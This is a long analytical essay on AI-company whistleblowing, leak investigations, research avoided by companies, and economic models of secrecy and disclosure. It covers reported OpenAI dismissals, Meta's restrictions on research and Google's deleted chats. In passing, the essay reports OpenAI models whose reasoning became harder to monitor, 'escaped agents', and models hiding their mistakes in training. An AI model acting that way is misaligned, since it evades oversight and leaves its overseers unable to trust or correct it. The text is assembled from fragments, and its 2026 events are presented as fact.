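| Wang | Gaining access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

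Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally. By his account, the company's head of safety told him that OpenAI no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

On October 9 OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack when Forlini asked about them. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

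They worked on a subject where those interests could conflict. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In July 2025 the three co-wrote a paper with others arguing that people can detect some dangers by reading this reasoning, but that future models may not allow it. Korbak had been investigating why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree on limits. On September 1 The Information published an article on the technique behind Astra and the concerns it raised. The researchers deny being the source and say the article damaged their own efforts to reach an agreement.

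EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report of October 22. According to the report, OpenAI's security staff had asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

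This detail may partly reconcile the two accounts. If OpenAI objected to the app, it could truthfully deny that it dismissed Korbak for talking to METR, and he could truthfully say that it had complained about how he did so. This explanation fits less well with Balesni's recollection, which concerns how much he talked to outsiders. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed or denied his version of that conversation.

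A company has good reason to dislike disappearing messages, because it can't check afterwards what its employees disclosed. But people who discuss a company's failures with an outside investigator may also have innocent reasons to want privacy. Greenblatt was one of the three investigators OpenAI had let into its offices to study the Hugging Face attack. If the messages were about that work, a complete record might have cleared the researchers, but the messages had disappeared and couldn't be used as evidence for or against anyone.

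### What remains unknown

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, or whether the disclosure did any harm. It calls its policies clear, but the researchers say the rules for the METR investigation were still being developed. Publishing the rules as they stood in August would help settle this. Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour about somebody sharing a board-level memo. They say OpenAI never raised it with them, so they had no chance to respond.

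The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treats other employees who do the same things. The rule looks like a pretext if engineers with no interest in safety policy use Signal for work and keep their jobs, but OpenAI's account becomes much more convincing if it has dismissed people on other teams for similar conduct. Wang's case needs the same comparison, because an accidental click that an employee reports within minutes would be an odd reason for dismissal by itself. OpenAI may know of something worse that she left out.

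By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the "pacing the frontier" petition. This is some evidence that the company tolerates dissent, and it probably doesn't dismiss people for holding such views. But signing a petition reveals no secrets. The three dismissed researchers combined strong views on safety with frequent contact with evaluators, a combination that a company worried about disclosure would watch closely.

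The researchers say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak, but they have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Employees clearly didn't stop talking to the press. Reuters' article on OpenAI's security lapses and Axios' article on unreleased models both appeared in November and relied on anonymous sources, though Axios also drew on people at Anthropic. The dismissals could have frightened people away from open disagreement and authorised work with evaluators without much affecting anonymous leaks. That would be bad for both the company and the public, since an evaluator can check an employee's claim and keep dangerous details confidential.

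California's whistleblower law, SB 53, may be of little use to someone in Korbak's position. It covers reports to the authorities or to an employer, and METR is neither. An employee who explains an incident to an evaluator as part of the job may also not be reporting a violation. The researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to give outside auditors less access. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI had said by October 23 that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, but it had given no date.

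### The dismissals of April 2024

OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner, who worked on a team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people, gave his account of the dismissal in a podcast interview that June. Much less is publicly known about Izmailov's case.

Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning. A company lawyer later questioned him about his views on AI and on government involvement, and asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company. OpenAI then searched his files and found that he had shared a document about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers.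 He said that he had removed the sensitive parts first and that sharing such drafts for comment was normal. These details come from Aschenbrenner himself, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the question about loyalty could not have done much for security, because a spy would have said yes without hesitation. An awkward answer is most likely to come from people who take the question seriously and can imagine putting public safety above the company. Aschenbrenner was also trying to protect OpenAI's secrets from foreign theft, the main danger security screening is supposed to address.

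His case resembles those of 2026. OpenAI accused a safety researcher of sharing too much with outsiders, the researcher replied that he had taken out anything sensitive, and the company found at least some of its evidence by searching his files after it had begun to question him. Korbak and Balesni were also working with outside researchers when they lost OpenAI's trust. However, these cases involve only five people in two and a half years at a large company, and OpenAI's reasons may have been sound in every case. Safety researchers deal with evaluators more than most employees do, so they have more opportunities to break the rules on sharing information.

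Employees can draw a lesson from a dismissal without knowing who was right. If a person of good reputation loses a job over contact with outsiders, and the company doesn't explain which contact was forbidden, cautious colleagues will avoid all of it. A detailed explanation would frighten fewer people, because they could see which conduct was still safe. OpenAI could at least describe the rule that the people it dismissed broke, even if it can't give more detail without revealing the sensitive information or infringing their privacy.

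### Leak investigations at Meta

Meta's investigations seem to have been broader. In February 2025 the company told The Verge that it had dismissed roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information and expected to dismiss more. In March it was reported to be building a team to find insider threats.

"Insider threat" is a standard term in corporate security that covers spies, thieves, careless employees and people who talk to reporters. A company can have legitimate reasons for an insider threat team. But if managers judge the team by how many leaks it stops, it has no reason to treat an employee who exposed a danger to the public differently from one who revealed the design of a new headset. Someone else in the company would have to make that distinction, ideally before the employee is dismissed.

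AI could make these investigations much less work. The effort of searching everyone's messages and files gives an anonymous source some protection. A language model with access to those records could compare a newspaper article with thousands of internal documents and list the people who had opened the closest matches. The engineer in OpenAI's recording-device case allegedly searched with an internal AI tool, so such software can already be useful.

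Such a tool would also flag innocent people. Suppose it flags the source of a leak nine times out of ten, but also flags 1% of everyone else. In a company of 1,000, it would flag about ten innocent employees for every leak, and a flagged employee would have only about a one in 12 chance of being the source. A careful company would treat the result as a starting point for an investigation, but a less careful one might begin by investigating whichever flagged employee has complained the most.

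The tool could discourage disclosure just by existing. Even before this technology existed, two of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who obtained anonymity later lost it. An employee who expects a model to read every message they have sent at work may decide that only an official, legally protected report is worth the risk.

### Achiam's objection

In 2024, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the "Right to Warn" letter, arguing that it can be dangerous to let staff decide for themselves when to disclose confidential information. The same arithmetic that makes insiders a deterrent supports his concern, because the decision to disclose falls to whoever has the worst judgement, however sensible the others are. If 50 employees know a dangerous technical detail, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the public ought to see it, the chance that at least one will publish it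 is 39%.

The letter makes an exception for trade secrets and requires that other processes have failed first, but this only partly addresses Achiam's objection, because each employee would still judge when those processes had failed. The objection is strongest when the information could help someone build a weapon or steal a model, and much weaker when an employee discloses that a company skipped a test, because even a mistaken disclosure of that kind would mostly harm the company.

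Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signatories called the company reckless but offered few details. This could mean that safety staff are careful with confidential information even when they are angry, but the signatories also said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, so their restraint doesn't show how they would behave without those agreements.

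Leaders may also stop confiding in safety staff whom they can't trust to keep quiet. Suppose a safety researcher's advice at a planning meeting is worth $1 million to the company, and a leak of the discussion would cost it $20 million. A manager who thinks only about money will invite the researcher if the chance of a leak is below 5%. Most people would fall below that threshold, but a researcher who has publicly reserved the right to disclose might not. If the manager left that researcher out, the company would make its plan without advice that could have improved it.

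If the meeting is instead about a breach whose exposure would cost $500 million, the researcher's advice is worth the same as before, but the manager will invite them only if the chance of a leak is below 0.2%. Hardly anyone with a conscience would be that unlikely to leak. Promising to be more discreet might get safety staff back into ordinary meetings, where their advice is useful, but to get into the meetings where leaders discuss breaking the rules, they would have to promise something close to silence.

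Trust that depends on such a promise can't serve as a check. If leaders are sure that a researcher will never disclose anything, they can hear the researcher's objections and go ahead anyway. The researcher may still persuade them, which helps a good deal when leaders mean well and have overlooked something, but adds nothing to the threat of disclosure.

An AI company could expect its staff to keep product plans and research methods secret, while accepting in writing that they may report a broken safety commitment to a named regulator or evaluator. Doctors and lawyers work under similar rules. They keep most of what they hear secret, but in many places they may or must speak if someone's life is in danger, and people still confide in them. Leaders planning to break a safety commitment would still try to exclude such employees from discussions, but leaders with only ordinary secrets to protect,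 such as a launch date, would have little reason to, provided both sides knew in advance which disclosures the rule allowed.

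## Avoided research and unwritten records

A company that restricts access or screens its staff still has something to hide and people who might reveal it. It can avoid that risk by never producing the knowledge. It might skip a study, narrow the question until no answer could embarrass it, send the work through lawyers so that courts can't easily demand it, or avoid discussing it in writing.

### Why a missing study can do more harm than a hidden one

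When a company hides a bad test result, a few people still know about it. They may quietly fix the fault, show the result to a new chief executive, or disclose it years later. If nobody ran the test, none of this can happen, however much the staff care about safety.

The threat of disclosure can make it cheaper for a company not to look for faults in its models. Suppose a company can spend $1 million to study a new model. The study has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would cost $5 million to fix, and a 10% chance of instead finding one that would cost $100 million to fix. If it weren't fixed, either fault would cost the company $30 million in accidents, and the public much more.

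If the company doesn't fear disclosure, it runs the study, fixes the cheap fault and ignores the expensive one. Its expected cost is $4.5 million, compared with $6 million if it skips the study. Now suppose that knowingly leaving a fault in place would also carry the $176 million expected cost of exposure from the earlier example. The company would then have to fix the expensive fault too, which raises the expected cost of running the study to $11.5 million. Skipping the study still costs $6 million, so the company skips it and even the cheap fault goes unfixed.

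This assumes that nobody would blame the company for skipping the study. If the expected cost of people finding out were more than $5.5 million, running the study would again be the better choice.

### Meta's research after the Haugen disclosures

In the fall of 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed internal research to the press and Congress, including findings that Instagram harmed teenagers' mental health. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg asked senior managers in September 2021 whether the company should stop studying such harm.

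9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* (2026) quotes an email Zuckerberg wrote that year. He said Apple didn't seem to study these problems, so it had no collection of studies on the drawbacks of its approach, and he added, "This has worked surprisingly well for them." He also thought Meta attracted more criticism because it reported more child abuse material, which made the problem look worse on its platforms. 9to5Mac objects that Apple doesn't run a social network. The objection to the comparison is fair, but Zuckerberg was right about the incentive. A company that measures a harm creates evidence that can be leaked and used against it, and a competitor can avoid that risk by not measuring the harm.

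Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, continued the research but changed who controlled it. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) dates the new rules to the fall of 2021, immediately after Haugen's disclosures. News reports from the time fit that date. *Meta goes into lockdown* (Heath, 2021) reported that legal and communications staff withdrew an approved talk from an internal research summit in early November because its contents might leak. The talk was about how researchers can cope with bad press. *Meta Reorganizes Research Team and Deploys ‘Few-Shot’ AI* (ETCentric, 2021) reported that by December Meta was moving researchers from its separate products into one central unit, a change that its head of research said would help them collaborate.

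Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had led research on young people's safety in virtual reality, testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 9, 2025. They belonged to a group of six current and former researchers who, as The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) summarises, alleged that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive research. Sattizahn describes controls at every stage:

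1. Before a study began, a lawyer assigned to the researcher reviewed the plan, and Meta restricted the topics, questions and methods.
2. During the study, Meta monitored the work and could order the researcher to stop.
3. Afterwards, Meta softened or removed findings, had recordings and notes destroyed, and limited who could see the report.

He adds that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm to users so that it could claim not to know about them.

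He says such control limited what his own surveys could measure. In his first studies of Meta's headsets, 44% of users said they had experienced some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, from rudeness to sexual advances. The harm caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. He says Meta then removed all questions about emotional and psychological harm from his research because the answers were too "risky" to know. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) recalls raising his objection with a company lawyer, who replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." Without those questions, his later surveys couldn't show whether the problem was growing or whether a new safety feature had reduced it. He writes that researchers often lacked the evidence they needed to argue for safer products.

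Savage had even less evidence. In Rev's transcript, *Meta Whistleblower Hearing*, she told senators that she could not say what percentage of children were harmed in virtual reality because Meta had not allowed her to find out. She turned to public reviews in Meta's app store, which contained alarming complaints, but she couldn't calculate a percentage from them. She had also proposed Project Horton, a study of how to identify users' true ages. Meta's chief technology officer approved it with a budget of more than $1 million, but she said the company later cancelled it without explanation.

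### Meta's reply

Meta called the claims "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents. In the statement, quoted in Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms*, it said it had never imposed a blanket ban on research with young people. It had approved nearly 180 studies related to Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, since the start of 2022, it said, on subjects including youth safety and well-being.

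The researchers had not alleged a blanket ban, and Sattizahn says they carried out many of the 180 studies themselves. Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, points out that an approved study may never take place, as happened with Project Horton. Meta told The Washington Post that it dropped Horton because it was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage answers that Meta released the parental controls before it approved the study, so they can't explain the cancellation.

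A company can approve 180 studies and still remove the most revealing question from each, so it would be more useful to know how many proposals Meta refused or narrowed, and why. A group of senators asked for this information in a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2025). They cited internal documents describing a "Social Issues Protocol", which required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying.

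Meta says that its lawyers only gave advice on the research and never edited results, while both witnesses say that lawyers rejected studies and rewrote findings. Sattizahn may have a grievance, since Meta fired him six months after he raised concerns about children's privacy, according to Senator Grassley in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), the official record of the hearing. But all six researchers made sworn statements, supported by thousands of pages of documents, and some still worked at Meta. Their account is probably right, at least about the general practice.

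### Fear of leaks or fear of lawsuits?

The order of events suggests that Haugen's disclosures led to the new rules, and two accounts give more direct evidence of the motive. Savage writes that research managers and her assigned lawyer told her the changes would "protect" researchers if their work "leaked", and Heath reported that the same concern was behind the withdrawn talk.

However, Haugen's disclosures also brought congressional scrutiny, and Meta faced lawsuits and pressure from regulators in the same period. According to the letter from Senator Blackburn's office, company lawyers cited "regulatory concerns" and risks to Meta's reputation when they refused studies. American privacy law also restricts what a company may do with data from users it knows to be under 13, so Meta had a reason not to learn its users' ages even if nobody had leaked anything. Savage herself blamed the end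 of Project Horton on the number of accounts Meta would have had to close.

The measures themselves offer some clues, because not all of them work against both dangers.

| Measure | Does it help against a leak to the press? | Does it help against a court's demand for documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Let fewer people read a report | Yes | No |
| Involve a lawyer, so that the work may be privileged | Very little | Yes, if the court accepts the claim |
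| Use vaguer words | Yes | Yes |
| Destroy recordings and notes | Yes | Yes, unless the company had a duty to keep them |
| Never ask the question | Yes | Yes |

Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep confidential legal advice out of court, but an employee can give a privileged memo to a reporter as easily as any other document. At the hearing, both witnesses confirmed that Meta had advised researchers to involve lawyers for the sake of privilege and to avoid words such as "illegal". Involving lawyers makes sense mainly as a defence against lawsuits and regulators, but Meta seems to have feared leaks too, because withdrawing a talk from an internal summit makes sense mainly as a defence against them.

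Most likely, Haugen's disclosures triggered the change, while fear of lawsuits did much to shape it and keep it in place. That fear was reasonable. *Written Testimony* (Lanier, 2026) describes a Meta diagram, shown as trial evidence, of how social media use and poor mental health reinforce each other. Legal privilege was also an imperfect defence. The newsletter After Babel reports that in October 2025 a judge in Washington applied the crime-fraud exception to Meta's claim of privilege in a separate case. This exception removes the protection when a client has used a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud.

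With only one company and no comparison group, nobody can say how much research Meta would have dropped if it had faced the lawsuits without the leak. But the possibility that a company will drop research after a leak can discourage disclosure. Savage told the senators she worried that her testimony would put her former colleagues and the whole field of user research at Meta at risk.

### Google's deleted chats

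Google avoided written evidence for years because it was afraid of litigation, not leaks. Three federal judges criticised the practice in antitrust cases.

In a case over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found in March 2023 that the company had left employees to decide which chats to keep as evidence. Its system deleted many chats after 24 hours unless someone changed the setting. He concluded that Google had intended to withhold evidence from its opponents, and later allowed the jury to infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found against the company in December 2023.

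In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He also examined the company's guidance on written communication. Google had trained employees to avoid terms such as "market share", and staff copied lawyers into emails to make them look privileged. Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. He imposed no sanctions, because they would not have changed his findings on whether Google had broken the law. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in a case over advertising technology, said that Google's conduct might well deserve sanctions, but she too could decide the case without them.

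The same habits would weaken an insider's disclosure. An employee who remembers a deleted chat can describe it to a reporter but can't prove what was in it. A court can hold the missing record against the company, but newspaper readers may see only the employee's word against the company's.

A company can't leave everything unwritten. A large firm needs accurate records to run well, as Kleven and colleagues argued in work on taxes. An AI company can't train a model without logs, and its engineers need test results to improve it. But the company doesn't need an email pointing out that the results break the safety policy. An insider might then have all the figures but no proof that leaders understood what they meant.

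### Dangerous-capability tests

There is no public evidence that an AI company has skipped a test for dangerous abilities because it feared disclosure. Meta's and Google's actions support only an inference about what AI companies might do.

The companies' safety policies give them a reason to avoid some results. A company that hasn't found a dangerous ability doesn't have to add the safeguards for it, and can release the model sooner. A team could postpone a test, give the model fewer tools or less time, or stop as soon as it has a result that permits release. The company could still publish a genuine report, and if the policy is vague about methods, an insider might have no broken promise to expose.

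AI companies are probably less likely than Meta to avoid research outright. They sell capability, so they want to know what their models can do, and scarce safety researchers might leave if a company forbade their work. A company trying to stay ignorant would also not have looked for some of what OpenAI disclosed in September, such as models hiding their mistakes in training. The danger that companies will choose not to know is greater for information with little commercial use, such as how often staff depart from a testing procedure or how many accidents they narrowly avoid.

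### Internal incident reports

The closest thing to an observed case is the disputed claim by Reuters' sources that some people at OpenAI resisted a wider investigation of its escaped agents. If the sources are right, OpenAI may have missed a chance to find more incidents, but their account doesn't establish that people resisted because they feared disclosure.

Now that OpenAI may publish the incidents its employees flag, some employees might mention an odd event to a colleague instead of flagging it, though nobody has reported this. The company would avoid embarrassment, but it would also lose the warning. Warnings failed to reach the right people before the Hugging Face attack, and this would happen more often if employees stopped writing down what they saw.

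### Self-censorship in compliance reviews

An outside reviewer who talks to a company's staff might learn things the company has not written down. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examine reviews in which an independent body checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. They warn that employees may withhold or alter information because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking will change anything, want to protect their pay, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement.

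Another reason, similar to the one at Meta, is that a review showing that a company knew about a potential harm and did not respond properly may help to prove negligence in a later lawsuit. Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which groups behaved dishonestly when they shared a reward, and suggest that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could act as such a reward. Their evidence comes from other settings, so it remains unknown how much staff at AI companies censor themselves. Some of the evidence suggests that staff can be more open with a reviewer, since employees sometimes disclose problems they have kept from senior managers.

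Even moderate self-censorship could make a review unreliable. Suppose a reviewer interviews five people who know that their team shortened a test. If each has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it, the reviewer has an 83% chance of finding out. If fear lowers each person's chance to 5%, the reviewer's chance drops to 23%.

Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews, strong whistleblower protection and clear rules about what staff may tell a reviewer. They also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance. That could backfire, because a team that loses money when a reviewer finds a breach has one more reason to keep quiet about it. Paying people to report problems seems safer.

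A company could also hire a law firm as its reviewer, and legal privilege may then protect the interviews and findings. Staff might speak more freely, and leaders might be more willing to order the review. But the company could use privilege to keep a bad result from regulators and courts. A privileged review does most for safety if people who can delay a release, such as the board, receive the full findings.

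Reviewers can't check a result that doesn't exist, but they can notice when a test required by the framework is missing. Legal duties to test and keep records would make more of these omissions visible. When no rule requires a study, the researcher who proposed it and the managers who refused may be the only people who know that the company decided against it. The six Meta researchers showed that insiders can expose such refusals, but they did so almost four years after the rules changed.

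## When the threat improves conduct on balance

A company tempted to break a safety commitment can comply, breach it openly, meaning without hiding the breach from its own staff, or breach it secretly, by telling fewer people or choosing them for their loyalty. A secret breach is less likely to come out, but secrecy also sets the company back by an amount C, because the work goes more slowly, excluded colleagues can't catch mistakes, and the people who know may want to be paid for their silence.

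In the 40-person example, the company gains $100 million from the breach, but an open breach has an expected cost of $176 million. If the company tells only five people, the chance of disclosure falls to about 14% and the expected cost to about $35 million. A secret breach is therefore profitable if C, the cost of secrecy, is below about $65 million. Above that, the company does best to comply.

Let G be the gain from a breach, and E the expected cost of exposure. The company complies only if both of these conditions hold:

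G < E(open)

G < E(secret) + C

A company that is going to breach anyway will hide the breach if C is less than E(open) − E(secret), which is $141 million in the example. What it does depends on how much it stands to gain:

| Gain from the breach | Average result of an open breach | Average result of a secret breach | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | −$146 million | −$5 million, minus C | Complies, whatever C is |
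| $100 million | −$76 million | $65 million, minus C | Complies only if C is above $65 million |
| $200 million | $24 million | $165 million, minus C | Breaches secretly if C is below $141 million, and otherwise openly |

A heavier penalty still deters some breaches when the company can hide them. If exposure cost $1 billion instead of $500 million, a secret breach that gained the company $100 million would be profitable only if C were below about $29 million. In this model, a stronger threat never makes a compliant company start breaking its commitments, because a company with nothing to expose loses nothing from the threat. The threat does harm when it leads a company to hide a breach it would otherwise have committed openly, since fewer people can then correct it, or when the company also restricts access to projects in which nobody is doing anything wrong.

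C also depends on what the company has done for other reasons. Hiding a breach is hard when all employees read each other's documents, but it takes almost no extra effort if the company has already restricted who can see what to guard against spies.

### Honest projects that get closed off

Managers rarely know in advance which project will embarrass them, so a company that fears disclosure may restrict access to all its projects. It may also do this because it fears false accusations. If it restricted only the projects where it had something to hide, staff would know where to look, so a company hiding something about one project has a reason to restrict many harmless ones too.

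The threat does the public more good than harm if

a × H > b × h + k × w

Here *a* is the number of breaches the threat prevents, and *H* is the harm each would have done. The threat also drives *b* breaches into secrecy, which adds harm *h* to each. Fear of disclosure leads the company to close off *k* honest projects as well, and *w* is the expected harm from each project's loss of oversight.

Suppose a company has 100 projects, its leaders are tempted to breach commitments in 10 of them, and each breach would cost the public $1 billion. The threat of disclosure makes them comply in six cases and hide their breaches in the other four, and each hidden breach does an extra $200 million of harm. The public is $5.2 billion better off. Now suppose the company also closes off the other 90 projects, and the lost oversight gives each an additional 5% chance of a $1 billion accident. The expected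 cost is $4.5 billion, so the threat still does a little good on balance. If the additional chance were 6%, the expected cost would be $5.4 billion and the threat would do net harm. But if the company closed off only 30 of those projects, the additional chance would have to exceed about 17% for the threat to do net harm.

Nobody has measured these quantities at an AI company, but there are probably many more honest projects than breaches. Even a small loss of oversight on each honest project could therefore determine whether the threat improves conduct on balance.

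### Assange's secrecy tax

Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, expected secrecy to hamper guilty organisations much more than innocent ones. In *State and Terrorist Conspiracies* (2006), he asked readers to picture the members of an authoritarian government as nails in a board, with twine linking those who communicate and thicker twine for more important communication. The total thickness of the twine represents what he called total conspiratorial power, the group's ability to think, act and adapt together.

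Assange applied this idea to leaks in a post of December 31, 2006, which History of Information's *Wikileaks Manifesto* reproduces. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The more secretive or unjust an organisation is, the more its leaders fear leaks.
2. Frightened leaders cut back on efficient internal communication, and so pay what he called a "secrecy tax".
3. The organisation becomes worse at understanding its situation and adapting to it.
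4. Unjust organisations create opponents and often have only a narrow advantage over them, so even a modest loss of ability can bring them down.

A company that seals its teams off from one another could lose most of the links between its staff. If 40 people can all talk to each other, there are 780 links between them, whereas a group of five has only 10. Dividing the 40 into four sealed teams of ten leaves 180 links, a cut of 77%. The real loss would be smaller, because a company would try to keep its most important links.

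In the three-option model, the secrecy tax is part of C. If secrecy made a $1 billion project 7% less valuable, C would be at least $70 million, and a company that stood to gain $100 million from a breach would comply. If the tax is that high, Assange's argument is a reason for optimism about the threat of disclosure.

The need for secrecy probably hinders a large project a lot and a simple omission only a little. Hundreds of engineers who can't talk freely will build a worse product, but five executives who agree to skip a test barely need to communicate. Many breaches of safety commitments would be omissions like this.

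Another weakness is that Assange largely equated secretive organisations with unjust ones. An honest AI company has to protect its model weights, so secrecy makes it somewhat less efficient too, while a reckless company may pursue a dangerous strategy openly. Leaders can also choose which staff are hampered by secrecy. If they let the engineers who build a model talk freely but keep its safety reviewers uninformed, the project may become much less safe without slowing down much.

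Assange also wanted his targets to fail. He was writing about authoritarian governments and hoped more open ones would replace them. But a badly run AI company may keep training powerful models for years, and during that time the public needs it to notice its mistakes.

### When poor communication endangers the public

Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng modelled a company in which a manager discovers a defect, such as a safety flaw, and decides whether to tell an employee, who can then fix it or report it to a regulator. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* explains that moderate rewards for reporting work well because managers still share what they know. If the rewards are too large, employees prefer reporting the defect to fixing it. Managers expect this and stop telling employees about defects, so fewer people report anything and the defect remains.

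For example, suppose an employee could fix a fault and save the company $10 million, but might instead report it to the regulator, which would cost the company $50 million. A manager who thinks only about money will tell the employee about the fault if the chance of a report is below about 17%. If a new reward for reporting raised that chance from 10% to 30%, the manager would say nothing. The actual chance of a report would fall from 10% to zero, and nobody would fix the fault.

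Zheng illustrates this with the blood-testing company Theranos. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, tightly controlled information about its faulty devices, so employees had difficulty working out how serious the problems were. Patients received wrong diagnoses. The company eventually collapsed, much as Assange would have predicted, but that did not undo the harm. Theranos doesn't show that whistleblower rewards cause secrecy, and Nan and Zheng's result comes from theory, not data.

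The model fits AI companies imperfectly. It assumes that the manager learns of the defect first, but employees who test an AI model usually see the result before any executive does. The new AI laws also offer whistleblowers no rewards, so there is little danger yet that rewards are too large. That could change if legislators followed Beri and Baker's suggestion to offer AI insiders a larger share of penalties than the SEC does.

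Managers can also mislead their staff instead of keeping them uninformed. Banerjee, Hu and Kim (2024), in *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication*, modelled a manager who can divert a company's money, and who privately tells an employee how well a project is going. The employee uses this message to decide what to do, and may leak it. The company's value is

V = ω − β(a − ω)²

where ω is what the project earns, a is the employee's action, which works best when it matches ω, and β measures how much a mismatch matters. If the employee is wrong by 0.2, the company loses 0.04 when β is 1 but 0.4 when β is 10.

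Stronger incentives to leak make the manager divert less money. But they also make investors pay more attention to leaks, which gives the manager more reason to exaggerate in private messages in case one gets out. The employee then makes worse decisions. If β is large enough, strengthening the incentives past some point does more harm than good. Better mandatory public reporting, by contrast, reduces both diversion and exaggeration, because investors rely less on leaks when they have good official information.

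β is probably large for safety work, because staff who believe an exaggerated test result may leave out a safeguard. This is a good argument for requiring companies to publish more about their tests, whatever protection insiders have. However, Banerjee and colleagues measure the value of the company, not the harm it does to others. Legislators might accept some loss of efficiency at an AI company in return for fewer breaches.

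A company can also build the distortion into its warning systems. Nan's *Whistleblowing and Information System Design* models a manager who decides in advance how accurately a system will warn of defects. If nobody can blow the whistle, a manager who wants to maximise the company's value chooses a perfectly accurate system. If whistleblowing is possible and the reward is large enough, the manager chooses a system biased towards pessimism when a defect seems unlikely and towards optimism when one seems likely. At an AI company, such a system could understate the risks of the models most likely to be dangerous.

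### Effort and hush money

Protecting whistleblowers can also weaken managers' control over careless employees. Ting (2008) modelled a government agency in which an employee's effort determines the quality of a project. A manager decides whether to approve the project and whether to discipline the employee. The employee can bypass the manager and reveal the project's quality to a politician, who may reverse the manager's decision.

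Whistleblower protection always helps when the manager tends to reject projects, because it stops the manager from suppressing effort. But if the manager tends to approve projects, protected employees may put in so much less effort that the politician would do better to ban whistleblowing.

AI companies look like Ting's unfavourable case, since their leaders usually want to release models. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 projects are bad and the manager approves them all. Whistleblower protection then makes employees less careful, and the number of bad projects rises to 30. If whistleblowers stop a quarter of these, 22 or 23 still go ahead, more than the original 20. Protection reduces the number of bad projects that go ahead only if whistleblowers stop more than a third of the 30.

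Effort would probably not fall this much at a frontier AI company. Sought-after researchers can quickly find other jobs, so managers already have little power to frighten them into working harder. A dangerous release could also do far more harm than the loss of a few good projects, which makes a whistleblower's information more valuable.

*Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms* (Friebel and Guriev, 2012) describes another drawback, which arises when leaders pay for silence. In their model, a chief executive wants to overstate the company's results, and two division managers each succeed or fail. If one succeeds and the other fails, the chief executive reports two successes. The manager who failed can prove that the report is false and demand money to keep quiet, but the successful manager has no such proof. Because failure can bring this payment, both managers make less effort.

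Each manager works until the cost of a little more effort equals w − e × b, where w is the bonus for success, b is the hush payment, and e is the chance that the other division succeeds. The hush payment is multiplied by e because a manager's failure is worth money only if the other division succeeds. In a worked example from the earlier working paper, *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms* (2005), effort falls from 0.5 to 0.31 when the chief executive manipulates the results. The paper's equations imply that effort would fall to 0.33 even without hush payments, because a chief executive who plans to report success anyway has less reason to pay managers for achieving it. The threat of whistleblowing accounts for only about an eighth of the fall. It also makes manipulation less attractive, since the people at the top have to share the proceeds.

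Hush payments increase C. If each of the five people who know about the breach wanted $14 million, C would be at least $70 million and the breach would be unprofitable. Friebel and Guriev also describe other ways to buy silence, which they consider equally effective and probably more realistic. Leaders can pay staff partly in shares, so that everyone loses money if the truth comes out. They can promote potential whistleblowers, although this rewards people whose divisions failed. They can overlook a subordinate's own misconduct, because someone who has broken the rules can't easily accuse the boss. Paying in shares is a particular concern at AI companies, which often pay staff in equity anyway.

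### How reports can weaken other checks

*Whistleblowers and Product Safety* (Shy, 2025) gives a more favourable analysis. It considers a manufacturer that can cut costs in a way that makes its products more dangerous and that only its workers can see. The risk that a worker will report this gives the manufacturer a reason not to do it, but only if the regulator would respond by making it produce the goods again. Requiring the manufacturer to compensate injured customers strengthens that reason.

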